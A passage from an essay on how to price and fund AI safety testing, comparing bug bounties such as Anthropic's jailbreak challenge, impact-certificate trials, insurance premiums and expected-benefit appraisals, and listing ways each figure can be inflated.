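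A bounty puts a price on a successful attack but not on a clean result, because the developer pays only when someone demonstrates an attack that works. In an earlier Anthropic programme, with a top reward of $15,000, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype, and nobody found one attack that worked on all ten forbidden questions. At $250 an hour, that effort would have cost at least $750,000. If nobody had taken part, there would also have been no successful attacks. When a reward goes unclaimed, the number of participants and hours therefore matters far more than the size of the reward. In February 2025, Anthropic opened an updated version of the safeguards to the public. Within about a week, four people had passed all eight levels of the challenge, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

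An unclaimed bounty may only mean that the search wasn't worth anyone's time. For someone who values her time at $250 an hour, a $25,000 reward justifies 100 hours of work if she is certain to succeed, but only ten hours if her chance of success is one in ten. A criminal group that expects to earn millions from an attack would search for much longer.

Bounties of this size also can't pay for a thorough test. The invented team has a 6% chance of finding a serious flaw. If the developer paid only for findings, the team would need about $6.7 million per finding to cover its $400,000 cost on average. That is less than the $10 million the developer would save by catching the flaw, but 267 times the $25,000 bounty. A developer should therefore pay a fixed fee for careful searches and use bounties to attract people with ideas that the hired team lacks.

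### Paying after the result is known

A funder could wait to see how useful a piece of work turns out to be before deciding what to pay. An impact certificate is a claim to the credit for the work, which its owner can sell to a funder. In a more ambitious version, investors pay for the work at the start in return for a share of the certificate, and profit if a funder later buys their share for more than they paid.

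In 2015, Christiano and Grace offered in *$10k of experimental EA funding* to buy certificates in ten rounds of $1,000 each. EA, or effective altruism, is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. *Impact purchase first round results* (2015) lists eight submissions in the first round. Christiano and Grace paid $600 for half of a blog post about donation matching, which valued the whole post at $1,200, and $400 for 3% of the organisation of a series of fan parties. Kuhn, who wrote the post, said in *Explaining impact purchases* that the buyers now owned half of the post's altruistic consequences, so readers should give him only half the credit for it.

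They declined to evaluate three of the eight submissions. For two, teaching on a course and arranging for others to translate papers, they couldn't easily separate one person's contribution from everyone else's. They also found it hard to evaluate the projects both accurately and quickly enough to justify the effort for such small sums.

By the third round, two other people were also buying certificates, and prices for the same work differed widely. Christiano and Grace paid a price that valued the founding of an effective altruism group in Melbourne at $119,000, while another buyer's price in the same round valued it at $50,000. By December, Christiano and Grace had spent half of the $10,000. According to *Final round of the impact purchase* (2015), they stopped trying to design rules that rewarded honest pricing because the rules made the process much more burdensome for everyone and still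 didn't work very well.

Later trials added investors:

| Trial | Money | Who agreed to buy or consider buying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting projects, 2023 | Investors paid $33,220 for 18 projects; funders paid back about $31,000 | The blogger Scott Alexander and the forecasting company Manifold | Investors made a profit on three projects |
| ACX Grants market, 2024 | Investors paid about $50,000 for 12 projects | Five funds, with decisions due in 2025 | Fewer investors took part than the organisers had hoped |
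| Manifold Community Fund, 2023–24 | $16,000 in payments to 12 projects | Manifold | The best projects had received no money from investors at the start |

The 2023 trial showed how much careful people can disagree about value. *Impact market mini grants results* (Alexander, 2023) describes a university course on reasoning that its investor had bought for $300. Alexander could value it at $100,000 under one set of assumptions about its students' future careers and donations. Five judges assessed each project, and the trial used their median, which was $7,500 for the course. For another project, one judge recommended $50,000 when the median was $1,000. Using the median prevents one enthusiastic judge from setting the price, but it also discards that judge's estimate when it is right.

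The investors also misjudged what the funders wanted. They put $8,000 into subsidies for a prediction market that the judges thought added little. Nobody invested in a news site about forecasts. Its founder built it with his own money, and the judges later valued it at $6,000. Across all 18 projects, the judges' median valuations totaled $21,125, 36% less than the investors had paid. Alexander and Manifold then chose to pay an extra $10,000 for two projects they especially liked.

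*Manifund Q1 retro learnings from impact certs* (2024) reports that Manifund, which ran the later trials, had not yet found a case where certificates led to better funding decisions. The 2024 ACX Grants market was at a disadvantage because it included only projects that had failed to get a direct grant. In the Manifold fund, a simple prize would have worked as well. Manifund's more recent account, *What happened to impact markets*, says that at a small scale the benefits weren't worth the complexity. It suggests that many founders could get the same benefits by starting an ordinary company and selling shares. Manifund still thinks impact markets are the best way to coordinate large-scale philanthropy, and plans to begin with pretend-money demonstrations.

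These trials were small, and none was a market for AI safety tests, so they don't prove that a larger one would fail. But safety tests are also harder to judge in hindsight. A funder can count a course's students after a year, but after a year without an accident it still can't tell whether a clean test helped. Payment after the fact is better suited to tools, such as a set of models with planted flaws. After two years, a funder could see how many assessors used the set and whether it exposed weaknesses in their methods.

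### What insurance premiums could reveal

Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, so their prices may be less biased than a developer's own estimates. If an insurer charged less to insure a tested model than an otherwise identical untested one, the discount would show how much the insurer thought the test result lowered its expected payouts.

In the invented case, full insurance priced at the expected loss would cost about $11.5 million less after a clean report. The test is worth less than that, because there is a 6% chance that the team finds a flaw and the developer has to pay for a delay. Averaging over both results gives the $10.2 million calculated earlier.

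A real policy would reveal much less. If it covered only the $40 million of harm that the developer would bear, the premium would fall from $4 million to $1.7 million. The expected harm to customers and the public would also fall, by about $9.2 million, but this wouldn't affect the premium.

Insurance premiums barely reflect catastrophic risk, because a policy limit caps what the insurer pays. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of a flaw, and releasing it with that flaw brings a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected damage is $10 million, but an insurer whose policy has a $50 million limit would count only $500 (0.10 × 1/10,000 × $50 million). A test that removed the whole catastrophic risk would therefore lower the premium by only about $500.

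Premiums also include the insurer's costs and profit, and a new insurer may set them low to win customers. With so few large developers, an insurer can't easily tell whether tested models cause smaller losses or whether careful companies buy more tests. It would learn more by comparing premiums for many business customers that use the same model with different safeguards. Even then, a discount would be evidence about ordinary insured accidents, not catastrophes.

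### How people could manipulate the figures

Any of these measures will become less reliable once somebody's income depends on it:

| Measure | How to inflate it | A partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Bill unnecessary hours, or relabel product work | Fix the fee in advance and compare timesheets with server logs |
| Market price | Charge a high fee for the test and give a hidden discount on other services | Publish all business between the two sides and seek competing bids |
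| Bounty | Report one weakness as several, or have an employee pass it to a friend | Pay once per underlying cause and exclude anyone with inside knowledge |
| Certificate | Let investors judge their own projects | Separate investors, judges and buyers |
| Premium discount | Hide earlier incidents from the insurer | Let the insurer refuse claims if the developer withheld incidents |
| Expected benefit | Choose convenient assumptions | Have someone else choose the assumptions before the test |

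Certificates have already led to a conflict of interest on a small scale. Alexander acknowledges that in 2023 Manifold's co-founder Austin Chen was an investor, judge and funder for the same project. Alexander decided not to worry about it, partly because it was a trial and partly because Chen was still giving away more money than he received. Those reasons would not be good enough with millions of dollars at stake.

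Certificates could also reward recklessness. An investor can lose no more than the money she put in, however much harm her project does, but she may earn many times that amount if it succeeds. She might therefore fund a team that publishes working attacks in the hope of forcing developers to fix the flaws, even if criminals are just as likely to exploit them first. A funder can discourage this by subtracting foreseeable harm from what it pays and by refusing to buy certificates for dangerous work, even when the work turned out well.

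Expected benefit is probably the easiest measure to manipulate without lying. With no other testing, the invented test is worth $10.2 million to everyone. If an appraiser assumes $300 million of harm instead of $200 million, the figure rises to $16.2 million. If she also assumes the team's detection rate is 88%, the top of its confidence interval, the figure reaches $23.8 million. She could defend both choices, because nobody knows the true numbers. Assuming more harm doesn't always raise the figure, though. At $1 billion, the test is worth nothing, because the developer should delay regardless of what the team reports.

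An appraisal should therefore give a range, list its assumptions and show which ones matter most. An honest appraisal of the invented test might read:

> We estimate that, before its result was known, this test was worth $2.2 million to $7.5 million to everyone affected, with a middle estimate of $5.1 million. The range reflects only our uncertainty about the outside team's detection rate, which is probably between 26% and 88%. We assume a 10% chance of a serious flaw, $200 million of harm if the developer releases a flawed model, and a $30 million cost of delay. We also assume that the developer's staff would find half of serious flaws independently of the outside team, and that the developer acts on every finding. If it acts on only half, the range and middle estimate both halve. If the chance of a serious flaw were 1%, our middle estimate would fall to about $0.5 million. We have not counted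 lessons for later models, effects on legislation or the risk of a catastrophe.

A funder who disagrees with one of these assumptions can replace it and recalculate. The appraiser should receive the same fee whatever figure she reaches, and neither the team nor the developer should choose her.
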